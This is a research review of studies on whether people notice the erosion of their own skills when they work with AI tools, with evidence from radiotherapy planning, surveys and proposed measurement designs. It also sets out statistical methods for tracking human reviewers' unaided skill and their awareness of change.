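In May 2026, a team led from Stanford University published two studies of everyday tasks that take less than five minutes, such as finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In the larger one, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people. In the second experiment, one group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them either alone or with a chatbot:

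| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided times well but expected AI to be about twice as fast as it was. On the easier tasks, they took about 10 seconds longer with AI than without it. They spent most of their time with AI writing the prompt and reading the reply.

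*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the smaller study with 1,237 people, found the same pattern. People predicted their unaided times accurately on average, but tasks with AI took 58 seconds longer than they predicted. The same team ran both studies with similar tasks, so the smaller one is not independent confirmation. People who used AI also found that the tasks took less effort, and the researchers suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time.

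Both studies compared one group's average prediction with another group's average time. Some people were in both groups, but the researchers did not compare anyone's prediction with her own time. The results therefore show that the public's expectations are too high on average, not that anyone misjudged her own work. People who have never used a chat window cannot be expected to know how long it takes to paste a question into it.

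Yet a little experience with AI did not correct the belief. In the third experiment of the larger study, some participants had to do two tasks with AI and others had to do them alone. Those who had used AI were then less inclined to agree that easy tasks were faster to do alone, and they chose AI for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Like METR's programmers, the participants had not seen how long the same task would have taken the other way.

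People may also underestimate how often they use AI. In the first experiment, one group said they would prefer to use it for 33% of the tasks, while another group, with a chatbot on the page, used it for 47%. Some used it to add 27 and 56. A worker who thinks she does most small tasks herself may be getting less practice than she believes. However, the first group was stating a preference, and having a chatbot directly below the answer box probably tempted the second group to try it.

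### Estimates of unaided performance

These experiments do not test whether people notice a loss of skill, although commentators often treat them as evidence that people fail to. Fernandes and colleagues measured how people judge assisted scores, Ren measured how well people recognise the AI's influence, and METR and the Stanford team measured beliefs about time. None of them tested the same people's unaided skill before and after a period of AI use, so they could not show whether it had declined or whether people had noticed. Aalto University's press release nevertheless connects the logic-problem results with "workforce de-skilling". Koch goes further and argues, perhaps correctly, that people who judge themselves by AI-assisted work can no longer tell how much their independent performance has declined.

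Fernandes and colleagues collected some evidence on one step in Koch's argument, the claim that people raise their opinion of themselves to match what they produce with AI. Before the first study, participants guessed that they would solve, on average, 11.6 of the 20 problems without AI. After solving all 20 with ChatGPT, they guessed again, and the average was still 11.6. Their average estimate of their score with ChatGPT, meanwhile, rose from 16.0 to 16.5. They evidently distinguished between what they could do with ChatGPT and what they could do alone.

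Their guess of 11.6 was probably about 2 points too high. Similar people without AI averaged between 9 and 10, though the researchers never tested these participants unaided. The guess was lower than the 13.6 that people in the second study gave after working alone. The session lasted only about 42 minutes, with ChatGPT in a separate window, so it shows little about people who have worked for years with an AI tool built into their jobs.

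## Professionals who report that their skills are fading

Some professionals who have worked with AI for months say they are losing their skills. If they are right, people can sometimes notice the decline without a test. The most detailed account is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of people who plan radiotherapy for cancer patients.

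### A year in radiation oncology

Radiotherapy has to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. A radiation oncologist directs the treatment, a medical physicist fine-tunes the machines, and a dosimetrist designs a plan that sets how much radiation goes where. Ehsan and colleagues studied a hospital system with five sites in North America during its first 12 months of routinely using a commercial AI tool, which they call RadPlan. RadPlan drafts a plan, and the clinicians review and adjust it.

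The study had 42 participants: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops and sat in on 52 work sessions in which participants thought aloud. They sorted the transcripts into themes. This gave them a detailed record of what people said and did, but they did not systematically measure anyone's skill.

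The tool was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

Some clinicians thought their skills were fading. An oncologist with 16 years' experience told Ehsan and colleagues, "My intuition is rusting," and they adopted the term "intuition rust" for a gradual dulling of expert judgment. He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but he did so less often after routinely using RadPlan, an AI tool. A physicist with 21 years' experience said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they were not perfect.

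One dosimetrist used to draw up three or four plans by hand, but the researchers saw that she now often stopped at one or two. When they asked about it, she said she might be skipping some of her "usual tinkering". By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they were slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier.

Good results with the AI therefore did not reassure everyone, although Macnamara and colleagues' argument predicts that they would. Many of these clinicians had worked for years without the tool, so they could compare their current work with their earlier work. Slower work is also easier to notice than a missed tumour.

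### Other explanations for what they noticed

The oncologist may sense that something is wrong less often because RadPlan's plans have fewer faults. The dosimetrist may make fewer plans because the first is usually good enough, which would be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability. Another dosimetrist said that she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without RadPlan, but faster planning had also let the hospital treat more patients.

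Ehsan and colleagues came closest to testing skill in an informal workshop exercise, when they asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI. The dosimetrists managed it, but took longer than they used to. The researchers give no earlier times for comparison, so the size of the slowdown is unknown. They also attribute a remark about having "unlearned some optimizations" to one of the dosimetrists, but the participant code beside the quotation belongs to a physicist.

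Participants may also have had reasons to emphasise the harm. Some feared that managers would see them as interchangeable, and one team used its records of the AI's mistakes to prevent a staff cut. But a clinician who fears for her job may not want to admit that she has got worse. The researchers were also looking for skill loss. They write that the clinicians' accounts "confirmed our hypothesis", and in the later workshops they and the participants designed measures against skill loss.

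### Near-misses that people had not connected

About halfway through the year, participants' concerns became more concrete. In one group discussion, an oncologist said that help from the AI "can't be at the cost of losing our instincts". A physicist called for time to practise by hand, and an administrator replied that this would be hard to sell when the AI had made everyone 15% faster. Participants then began describing near-misses (mistakes that could have harmed a patient but did not) that they had never connected with skill erosion.

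These clinicians remembered the mistakes but, like Kirsch's patient with the gloves, had not treated them as evidence about their own ability. A colleague's remark, not a question from the researchers, made them reconsider.

The clinicians may also have overcorrected. Near-misses happen without AI too, and once someone suggests that skills are fading, an ordinary slip can look like evidence of it. Ehsan and colleagues' account of the discussion does not give the number of near-misses or show that they had become more common.

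The discussion suggests that people may keep doubts about their skills to themselves. In a later workshop with new participants, one said, "Before, we each thought we're going crazy watching our skills rust." An employer who waits for staff to raise these doubts may therefore hear of them late.

A few participants acted on their concerns. One made a plan without the AI at least once a week. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. But Ehsan and colleagues describe the general trend as complacency, and they do not count how many people had noticed nothing.

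### Falling confidence at a German campus

A second study put numbers on people's confidence in their unaided ability. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology three times over about six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% of participants in the first survey to 96% in the third. The table shows how many said that they could solve problems on their own:

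| Type of problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100.0% | 94.1% | 100.0% |
| Difficult | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Complex | 70.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |

The fall from 90.0% to 72.7% is a change from 18 people out of 20 to 16 out of 22. If we treat the surveys as separate samples, the margin of error on this 17-point fall is about 23 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. For complex problems, 14 people said yes in the first survey and 14 in the third.

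The participants also changed between surveys. There were 21, 36 and 23 of them, so at least 15 people in the second survey were new. Hümmer and colleagues do not report matching anyone's answers from one survey to the next, so the fall does not show that any individual became less confident.

Part of the fall may come from the change in participants, since staff made up 57% of the first group but only 39% of the third. This cannot explain the whole fall, because even if every member of staff and no student had felt able to solve difficult problems, the first figure would have been 57%, not 90%. But the later participants may also have been weaker at maths, an ability the researchers did not measure separately.

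If individuals did lose confidence, they may have been right to. The share who used AI for difficult problems rose from 52% to 74%, so many were probably getting less practice. Someone who notices that she now starts with ChatGPT may be correct to conclude that she would do worse without it.

She may also feel less capable only because she compares herself with ChatGPT. A problem that takes her half an hour can seem beyond her once she has watched a chatbot solve it in seconds. Each survey included the same four maths problems, and the share of participants who rated the last one "complex" rose from 32% to 61%, which hints at such a shift. The confidence question was about difficult problems in general, so by the third survey people may have had harder problems in mind.

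Scores on the four maths problems cannot show which explanation is right, because participants were allowed to use ChatGPT and the scores therefore measure assisted performance. Overall, participants got 75.0% right in the first survey, 76.1% in the second and 72.3% in the third.

On the last problem, however, the share who thought their solution was correct rose from 64% to 94%, while the share who got it right stayed at about half. People may have become surer of answers they had reached with AI even as they became less sure of themselves. But the two shares may not cover the same people, and one summary table gives the final share of right answers as 13.0%, although 11 out of 23 is 47.8%.

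### Whose skills are people worried about?

Surveys of working professionals are larger, but they mostly measure worry. The widely reported finding that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worry about losing their skills comes from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 physicians, 152 nurses and 254 patients in the United States for the report in March 2026. Wolters Kluwer publishes medical reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in how clinicians use AI.

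The question printed above the results is "How concerned are you about deskilling?", without specifying whose skills. In the press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) describes deskilling as growing overreliance on AI that reduces the skills of clinicians in general. Sixty-eight percent of the patients were also concerned, and they were almost certainly not reporting a loss of their own clinical skills.

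News coverage presented the finding as worry about the respondents' own skills. Scientific American described the nurses and physicians as worried about losing "their skills", as did ThePrint's *77% of doctors scared of losing their skills due to AI* (2026). Some respondents may well have been thinking of themselves, but the answers do not show how many.

This largely resolves the apparent conflict with the American Medical Association's much lower figure for physicians concerned about their own skills. The 77% is more comparable to the 88% of respondents in that survey who had at least some concern about skill loss from AI.

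Wolters Kluwer also reports that 73% of the clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, but nobody tested whether they could. Since 74% were concerned about deskilling, at least 47% were both concerned and confident. They may have been worried about colleagues, trainees or the future.

*When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 70 senior executives in several industries. Half said they were already observing deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. Only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to deal with it.

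These executives were describing their organisations, not themselves. The surveys therefore answer different questions:

| Survey | Who answered | Whose skills | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | Physicians | Their own | 28% concerned |
| American Medical Association | Physicians | Today's students and residents | 70% concerned |
| Wolters Kluwer | Physicians | Not specified | 77% concerned |
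| Wolters Kluwer | Nurses | Not specified | 70% concerned |
| Goel and colleagues | Executives | People in their organisations | 50% already observing a loss |

Executives may notice a decline that their staff miss, but they mostly see work done with AI. Almost 90% cited people relying on AI output without challenging it, which was the most common warning sign. That may be complacency rather than a loss of skill, because staff who do not check the AI's work may still be able to do the work themselves. Goel and colleagues report no tests of skill. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026) presents the survey as showing which skills are "fading fastest", although the executives had rated which skills were most at risk.

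### Correct reports and false alarms

If 10 of a hospital's 40 dosimetrists say that their planning skills have declined (invented figures), the survey alone cannot show whether those ten are right or whether the other 30 have failed to notice a decline of their own. The skills of all 40 may have declined, or of none, or only of ten who didn't report it. The hospital could find out only by testing the dosimetrists without the AI.

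Professionals may believe their skills are fading when they aren't. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, review a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15% more issues per hour, on average, with an AI assistant. The agents kept part of that gain during system outages. An agent might notice during an outage that she was slower than the day before and conclude that she had lost her skill, even though she was still faster than before she had the AI.

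People may also notice a loss but underestimate it, as Dinerstein's participants did when they forecast how much Latin they would forget. A dosimetrist who says she is "a bit slower" could be much slower, or making mistakes she does not see.

Self-reports are more useful for deciding what to test. The radiotherapy staff named particular skills they felt were fading, such as making a plan by hand and sensing quickly that a complex plan was wrong, and their hospital could test both. But it should also test skills that they don't mention. The private pilots in Childs and colleagues' study judged their overall proficiency more accurately than their skill at individual manoeuvres, so clinicians who rightly sense that they are getting worse may be wrong about which skills they are losing.

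## Measuring awareness of skill loss

To find out whether its dosimetrists have noticed a loss of skill, the radiotherapy hospital would need to know how much they think they have lost as well as how much they have lost. Measuring overconfidence does not answer this, as two invented workers show. Anna and Ben both score 80 out of 100 without AI when their employer introduces the tool, and both score 68 a year later. Before each test, they predict their scores:

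| | First prediction | First score | Second prediction | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 80 | 78 | 68 |
| Ben | 80 | 80 | 78 | 68 |

Anna overestimates her score by 10 points both times, but her prediction and her actual score both fell by 12 points over the year, so her prediction reflects her full loss. Ben predicted his score correctly at first. His score has since fallen by 12 points but his prediction by only 2, so he has missed 10 of the 12 points he lost.

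A researcher who tested them only at the end could not tell them apart, because both predict 78 and score 68. Maier and colleagues' fractions experiment has this limitation because it had no test before the practice session.

The following score separates them:

awareness of change = perceived loss − actual loss

Anna scores 12 − 12 = 0 and Ben scores 2 − 12 = −10. A negative score means that someone has lost more than she thinks, and a positive score means that she exaggerates her loss. Perceived loss is the first prediction minus the second, and actual loss is the first test score minus the second, so we can also write:

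awareness of change = first bias − second bias

For Anna this is 10 − 10, and for Ben it is 0 − 10. Overconfidence that stays the same cancels out.

A score of zero does not mean Anna can safely work alone. If the job requires a 75, she and Ben both wrongly believe they still qualify. But Anna knows she is getting worse, so she has a reason to practise, while Ben sees little need to.

The average difference between perceived and actual skill loss can be zero for a group even when half its members exaggerate their losses and the other half overlook them. Researchers should therefore also check whether the people who lost more skill believe they lost more.

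### Asking people whether they have got worse

Asking Ben directly how much skill he has lost would be quicker and would need no earlier prediction. But his answer would rely on his memory of how good he was, and it may depend on his mood.

Research on memory suggests that people's reports of change in their own abilities may reflect their mood. *Subjective memory concerns and cognitive aging in Puerto Rican older adults* cites earlier findings that people's ratings of their present memory are more closely tied to test performance, while their ratings of decline are more closely tied to symptoms of depression. In *Longitudinal reference data for the German D-AMI in major depression*, 16 of 30 patients with depression said their memory had improved and only one said it had worsened. Their answers were unrelated to how consistently they recalled their memories from one interview to the next,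 but patients whose mood had improved more tended to report more improvement in memory. An exhausted employee might similarly report a loss of skill that she has not suffered.

Small differences in wording also change what a question measures. *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, a review of 11 studies, found that each measured awareness differently. One study asked patients whether their memory had become worse, and another asked whether they had more memory problems "than most". A patient whose friends are all forgetful could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

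Other researchers ask people how their ability has changed but check the answer against a test of present ability. In *Pathological correlates of impaired self-awareness of memory function in Alzheimer’s disease*, participants rated their memory compared with ten years earlier. The researchers compared these ratings with a relative's ratings and, separately, with the result of one memory test. Someone who has always had a poor memory could correctly report no change and still look unaware when their rating is compared with the test result.

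The safest approach is to have people predict their score before each test and also to ask them directly whether their skill has changed. If Ben's two predictions differ by 12 points but he says he is as good as ever, he has adjusted his opinion of himself without realising it.

### A study that could answer the question

A study of whether people notice the effect of AI on their skills could go like this:

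1. Employees look at a few sample tasks and predict their score on a test without AI.
2. They take the test. The researchers do not tell them their scores.
3. The researchers randomly assign them to work with or without AI for several months.
4. The employees predict their score on a second unaided test and say how much they think their skill has changed.
5. They take the second test, which has new tasks of the same difficulty.
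6. Before seeing any results, they estimate their score, how much it has changed, and what they would have scored in the other group.

The researchers withhold the first score because an employee who knew it could simply repeat it as her next prediction. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Second test scores of the two groups | Whether working with AI changed unaided skill |
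| One person's first and second scores | How much her performance changed, for any reason |
| A prediction and the score that followed | Her bias at that time |
| Perceived and actual loss | Whether she noticed the change |
| Awareness of change in the two groups | Whether AI makes change harder to notice |
| The second prediction and the estimate after the test | Whether working alone made her change her mind |
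| Estimated and actual difference between the groups | Whether people know what AI did to their skill |

Suppose Ben predicts 78 but guesses after the test that he got 69. In the terms used for patients with head injuries, he has emergent awareness but not anticipatory awareness. If the test were in colonoscopy, even taking it might not change his estimate, because a missed growth looks like normal tissue.

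The group without AI shows what would have happened anyway. If both groups lose 4 points, the AI probably did not cause the loss. But the result also depends on what the comparison group does instead. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), which proposes a similar trial with people who judge whether claims are true, illustrates this with an invented example. People who practised with AI later get 70% right without it, as do people who practised by hand, while people who did something unrelated get 60%. Practice with AI therefore looks no better than practice by hand, but better than no practice. Most employers would otherwise have staff do the work by hand, so practice by hand is usually the better comparison.

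Trattner also distinguishes the lasting effect of practising with AI from the immediate effect of switching it off. The radiologist in the opening example used to find 85 cancers alone. After practising with the AI, she found 93 with it and 76 without it, so she had lost nine. A hospital that turned off its AI for a day would measure the difference of 17 between her results with and without it, and could mistake that for her loss of skill.

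A study like this would have to be large. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, recommends that researchers who study students' ordinary AI use plan for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which means recruiting thousands of people. By the standard formula, a simple two-group trial needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1. Colleagues who share an office also influence one another, so the researchers might have to assign whole teams to each group, which would raise the numbers further.

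Many employees would also object to months without AI, as METR's programmers did. An employer that introduces a tool gradually could instead decide at random which teams get it first, and compare those teams with the ones still waiting.

### Confidence in single answers

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in each answer. Trattner recommends asking for the probability that the answer is correct. Many studies instead use a slider from "guessing" to "certain", but a mark three quarters of the way along may not mean the person expects to be right 75% of the time.

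The *Brier score* is a common summary of such probabilities. For each answer, we take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The radiologist's score for the ten scans in the first section is 0.249. If she had said "60%" for every scan, she would have scored slightly better, 0.240, even though identical ratings have no discrimination.

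This happens because the Brier score combines several things. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- **Calibration error** is the average squared gap between each level of confidence and the share of answers that were right at that level.
- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall. It is a form of discrimination.
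- **Uncertainty** is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of wrong ones.

Suppose a radiologist says "90%" for half of her scans and "60%" for the other half, and keeps doing so after her skill has declined:

| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Right when she says 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Right when she says 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
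| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.1650 | 0.2150 |

Her Brier score gets worse by 0.05, but 0.04 of this comes from the score's uncertainty term, which rose because she now makes more mistakes. That term would have risen just as much if she had noticed the decline and lowered all her ratings by 10 points. The remaining 0.01 comes from her failure to notice. If a study reported only the total, readers could mistake a loss of skill for a loss of self-knowledge.

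### Meta-d′

The AUC has a similar problem, because it tends to fall when skill falls. Psychologists designed a measure called *meta-d′* (pronounced "meta-d-prime") to correct for this. It builds on d′, which measures how well someone can tell two things apart, such as scans with and without cancer. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing. At a d′ of 2, someone who doesn't favour either answer gets about 84% right if both kinds of scan are equally common.

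Researchers estimate meta-d′ from a person's confidence ratings. It is the d′ that someone with perfect insight into their own answers would need to give equally informative ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*, which measures how informative the person's ratings are for their level of skill.

Suppose a radiologist's d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.2, lowering her accuracy from 84% to about 73%, and her meta-d′ falls from 1.6 to 0.96. Her M-ratio is 0.8 both times. Her confidence has become a poorer guide to which answers are right, but only because her skill has declined.

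In practice the correction is imperfect. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed a database of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants and concluded that no current measure is independent of how well people do the task. The M-ratio tended to be slightly lower in people with more skill, so a decline in skill could make someone's self-knowledge appear to improve. Some M-ratios were also implausible. The typical value was about 0.8, but in studies with fewer than 200 answers per person, 4% were negative and 10% were above 1.5.

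The M-ratio is also unstable from day to day. Rahnev examined data from 70 people who did the same task on six days. The M-ratio's reliability was 0.16 when calculated from 50 answers and 0.42 when calculated from 400, on a scale where 1 means people's results agree perfectly across days. Simpler measures such as the AUC were more stable, but they depend more on skill. A researcher who wants to follow one radiologist for a year therefore has no good option. Most of these measures also work only for tasks with two possible answers, so they can't be used for work such as drafting a contract or planning radiotherapy.

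Even a perfect M-ratio would not measure awareness of change. The radiologist in the Brier example still gives higher confidence ratings to the answers that are more likely to be right, but she doesn't realise that fewer of her answers are right than a year ago.

### Ratings from other people

Someone else may notice a decline that the person herself misses. *Spouse-Appraised Memory Functioning Predicts Memory Decline Better Than Subjective Memory Complaints* reports that spouses predicted participants' memory decline better than the participants themselves did. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 among 3,583 couples.

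A spouse sees someone forget appointments and lose keys at home, but a radiologist's colleagues rarely see her work without AI. To get useful ratings of her skill, researchers could ask colleagues to watch her work unaided, or to rate her unaided readings without knowing whether she made them before or after she started using AI.

### Chance differences between two tests

Anna and Ben's losses look precise, but test scores are partly luck, and subtracting one score from another combines the luck in both. If each test has 100 tasks, the standard error of Ben's loss is:

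√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.061

The standard error of Ben's measured loss is about 6 percentage points, so his loss of 12 points has a 95% margin of error of 12 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, he would have to do about 580 tasks in each test. Luck matters much less in a group of 200 people like Ben, where it adds a standard error of less than half a point to the average loss.

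Researchers should therefore be wary of counting how many people declined without noticing. Suppose a large group takes two such tests, everyone's true score stays at 80, and everyone correctly says nothing has changed. Roughly one in six will score at least 6 points lower the second time, and they will seem to have missed a real loss. Regression to the mean increases this share if an employer retests only its best performers, since some of them were lucky the first time.

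Luck can also make the people who have lost the most skill seem the least aware of it. Awareness of change is perceived loss minus actual loss, so someone who is unlucky on the second test gets both a larger measured loss and a lower awareness score. Guggenmos avoided a similar problem by splitting each participant's answers in half, then measuring skill on one half and metacognition on the other. Researchers could likewise use the odd-numbered tasks to identify who lost the most and the even-numbered ones to calculate awareness.

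If one test is harder than the other, the difference in scores would look like a change in skill. To prevent this, half of the participants can take version A first and the other half version B. Trattner warns that a difference in scores between two sets of questions does not measure skill loss if nobody has matched the sets for difficulty.

A statistically non-significant gap between perceived and actual loss does not prove that people have noticed their loss. Trattner recommends deciding in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and claiming equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 4 points and the average awareness score is −3, with an interval from −8 to +2, the study has not settled whether people noticed their loss.

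### Changed standards and misremembered baselines

People's standards can change as well as their skill. Suppose a radiologist rates herself 7 out of 10 before she starts using AI, and 5 after a year of watching it find very faint tumours. She may think she has got worse, or she may expect more of a radiologist than she used to. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call the second possibility *response shift*.

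If a worker rates her skill at 7 and later at 5, she may believe she has declined, or she may have raised her standards. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* describes one way to separate the two, called a *then-test*. Right after the second rating, the researchers ask her to rate her earlier self again by her current standards. If she gives her earlier self a 5, her standards have risen by 2 points and she sees no loss. If she still gives it a 7, she believes she has declined.

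A person asked to rate the skill she had a year ago may not remember it accurately. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* raises this objection in its title, and *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* found signs that faulty memory affects such ratings among older hospital patients. Other methods of detecting response shift also have weaknesses, and *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* reports an earlier review's conclusion that researchers should not take results from any of them at face value.

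Asking people to predict their test scores avoids much of this problem, because 78 correct scans out of 100 means the same thing both times, while a radiologist's idea of a "good" reader can change in a year. The radiologist might still imagine harder scans the second time, so everyone in the study sees sample tasks before each prediction.

Researchers often ask how people feel about a task, which is vaguer than asking how well they think they do it. *Five ways to get a grip on grouped self-assessments of competence* examined 27 reports on training programmes and found that 18 measured confidence or comfort, while only six measured perceived competence. A doctor can feel comfortable with a procedure she knows she does badly, for example because a colleague is always nearby.

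### Practice and dropout

Taking part in a study can itself change people's skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, and then alone again. Those who never asked the AI for help improved substantially from the first phase to the last. In a study of skill loss, familiarity with the test could hide part of the decline. If Anna has lost 12 points of skill but gains 4 from having seen this kind of test before, her score falls by only 8, and her correct belief that she has lost 12 looks like an exaggeration. Comparing her group with the group without AI helps, because both have taken the test before.

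The questions may also prompt people to practise. An employee who has to predict how well she would do without AI may start to worry and do more work by hand. She would then lose less skill than someone who was never asked, and the study would underestimate both the loss and how easily people overlook it. Trattner proposes checking for the effects of extra tests by giving them only to a random part of each group. Researchers could likewise ask only a random part of each group for predictions. If those people do better on the second test than the rest, the questions have probably affected their skill.

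Dropout can distort the results even more. Suppose 40 of 100 employees have noticed that they are getting worse, and half of those 40 avoid the second test because they expect to do badly. Of the 80 who take it, 20 have noticed, so awareness appears to be 25% instead of 40%. Trattner adds that similar dropout rates in both groups do not rule out bias, because different kinds of people may have left each group.

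Good incentives can limit dropout. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session of their experiment and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back. They did not announce the second test, and only 5% of students looked anything up in between. But the sessions were a week apart, and employees are much more likely to change jobs or lose interest over several months.

### The closest existing studies

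No published study appears to use the full design. Contractor and Reyes come closest. They tested students before they began, randomly assigned access to AI, tested the students again without it a week later, and asked them how they would have done in the other group.

Their results include a real case like Anna's. After the second test, students in both groups thought they had got about 37% or 38% of the questions right, when the average was 51%. Yet those who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect on their scores at 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9, while the others estimated it at 25.5. So people can badly misjudge their performance and still be about right, on average, about AI's effect on it. But the measured effect was uncertain, and the students had no established skill to lose.

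The students also rated their knowledge from 0 ("I know nothing about this topic") to 10 ("I am an expert"). Among those without AI, the average rating fell from 4.8 to 3.8 over the week, while their test scores fell from 57% to 50%. They evidently realised that they had forgotten something. But we cannot directly compare a one-point fall in ratings with a seven-point fall in test scores, so the ratings do not show whether they knew how much they had forgotten.

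Fan describes a longer experiment by Barcaui, in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. Trattner cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students. They estimated that AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI. In summarizing these studies, Fan and Trattner report test results but not what the students believed about their own abilities.

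Two trials in a public registry would each supply part of the answer. Fisman and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and Perceived Competence Bias*, registered their trial before it was due to start. They planned to assign about 400 students at Boston University to work with AI, work with another person, or join a control group over two days in April 2026. The main outcome is how competent the students think they are, and the public registration lists no later test of their skills. Chen and Yu (2025), in *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, registered their trial about a month after its stated start date. They planned to give 300 people access to AI during a set of tasks and have another 300 work alone. They would measure performance, but the registration lists no self-predictions and no later test without AI.

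Fan proposes a larger programme that would link records of students' AI use to unaided tests before and after, and randomly vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. The plan covers students' ability at both times but not their beliefs about it. Asking students to predict their scores before each test would add that with little extra effort.

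## Warning signs that oversight bodies could track

Few employers will run a randomised trial to find out whether their staff are losing skills. Hospitals, professional bodies and regulators need signs that are cheaper to collect and can be tracked during ordinary work. The table ranks six such signs by how much they can show about how well people perform without AI and whether those people have noticed a change.

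| Signal | What a worsening result may show | A false alarm | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided probe (a scheduled test or work sample with the AI off) | People do the task worse alone | This quarter's cases were harder | Revise the week before |
| Gap between predicted and unaided scores | People have not noticed how much they have lost | The test was harder than the sample tasks suggested | Predict a low score on purpose |
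| Catch rate for seeded errors | People miss more of the AI's mistakes | The planted errors were subtler | Flag everything |
| Override rate | People accept more bad advice | The AI has improved | Reject harmless suggestions |
| Review time | People check less carefully | Staff have learned the software | Leave the file open during a coffee break |
| Self-report | People feel they are getting worse | A colleague's remark made them worry | Give the answer that protects one's job |

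Only the unaided probe measures unaided skill directly. Asking people to predict their score beforehand adds a minute and shows whether they know how good they are. If they overestimate their score by more from one test to the next, they have failed to notice some of their loss of skill, as Ben did in the earlier example.

Self-reports come last, but they cost little and can suggest which skills to test.

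### Override rates and review times

Software can easily record how often people reject the AI's suggestions and how long they take to review them, but these numbers are hard to interpret.

A fall in how often a reviewer overrides an AI can mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewer has become worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose 10% of an AI's suggestions are wrong, and a reviewer rejects four in five of those and nothing else, so she overrides 8% of all suggestions. A year later, she overrides only 4%. The AI may have halved its error rate while she still catches four in five mistakes, or its error rate may be unchanged while she now catches only two in five.

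*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests comparing easy and difficult work. If a reviewer spends no longer on a complicated plan than on a simple one, or stops asking for more information when the stakes are high, she may have stopped checking properly. These comparisons are more useful than watching for a falling average because an employer can make them within a month, before the AI has changed much. But they don't measure what people can do alone, because the AI is on throughout.

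### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a mistake that an employer deliberately places in the work to see whether the reviewer catches it. The employer knows how many errors it planted and can keep their difficulty constant, so improvements in the AI do not distort the result.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these planted errors canaries and proposes that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. It calls missed canaries "direct evidence of degraded judgement", which is too strong. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of errors still misses one in ten, and a tired or complacent reviewer may miss an error she would never have made herself. If the catch rate falls, the employer should test how well the reviewer works without AI.

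The catch rate can also mislead if nobody records how often the reviewer flags work that is correct. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes for an airport screener, who can stop or pass a bag that does or does not contain a threat. From these, we can calculate d′, the measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct items flagged)

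Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% becoming 0. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Errors caught | Correct items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 90% | 11% | 2.5 |
| This year, if she flags less of everything | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| This year, if she has become worse at telling them apart | 80% | 11% | 2.1 |
| This year, if she has become worse but flags more | 90% | 21% | 2.1 |

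A manager who tracks only the catch rate would mistake a reviewer's growing reluctance to flag things for a loss of skill, and would miss a real loss of skill in a reviewer who makes up for it by flagging more.

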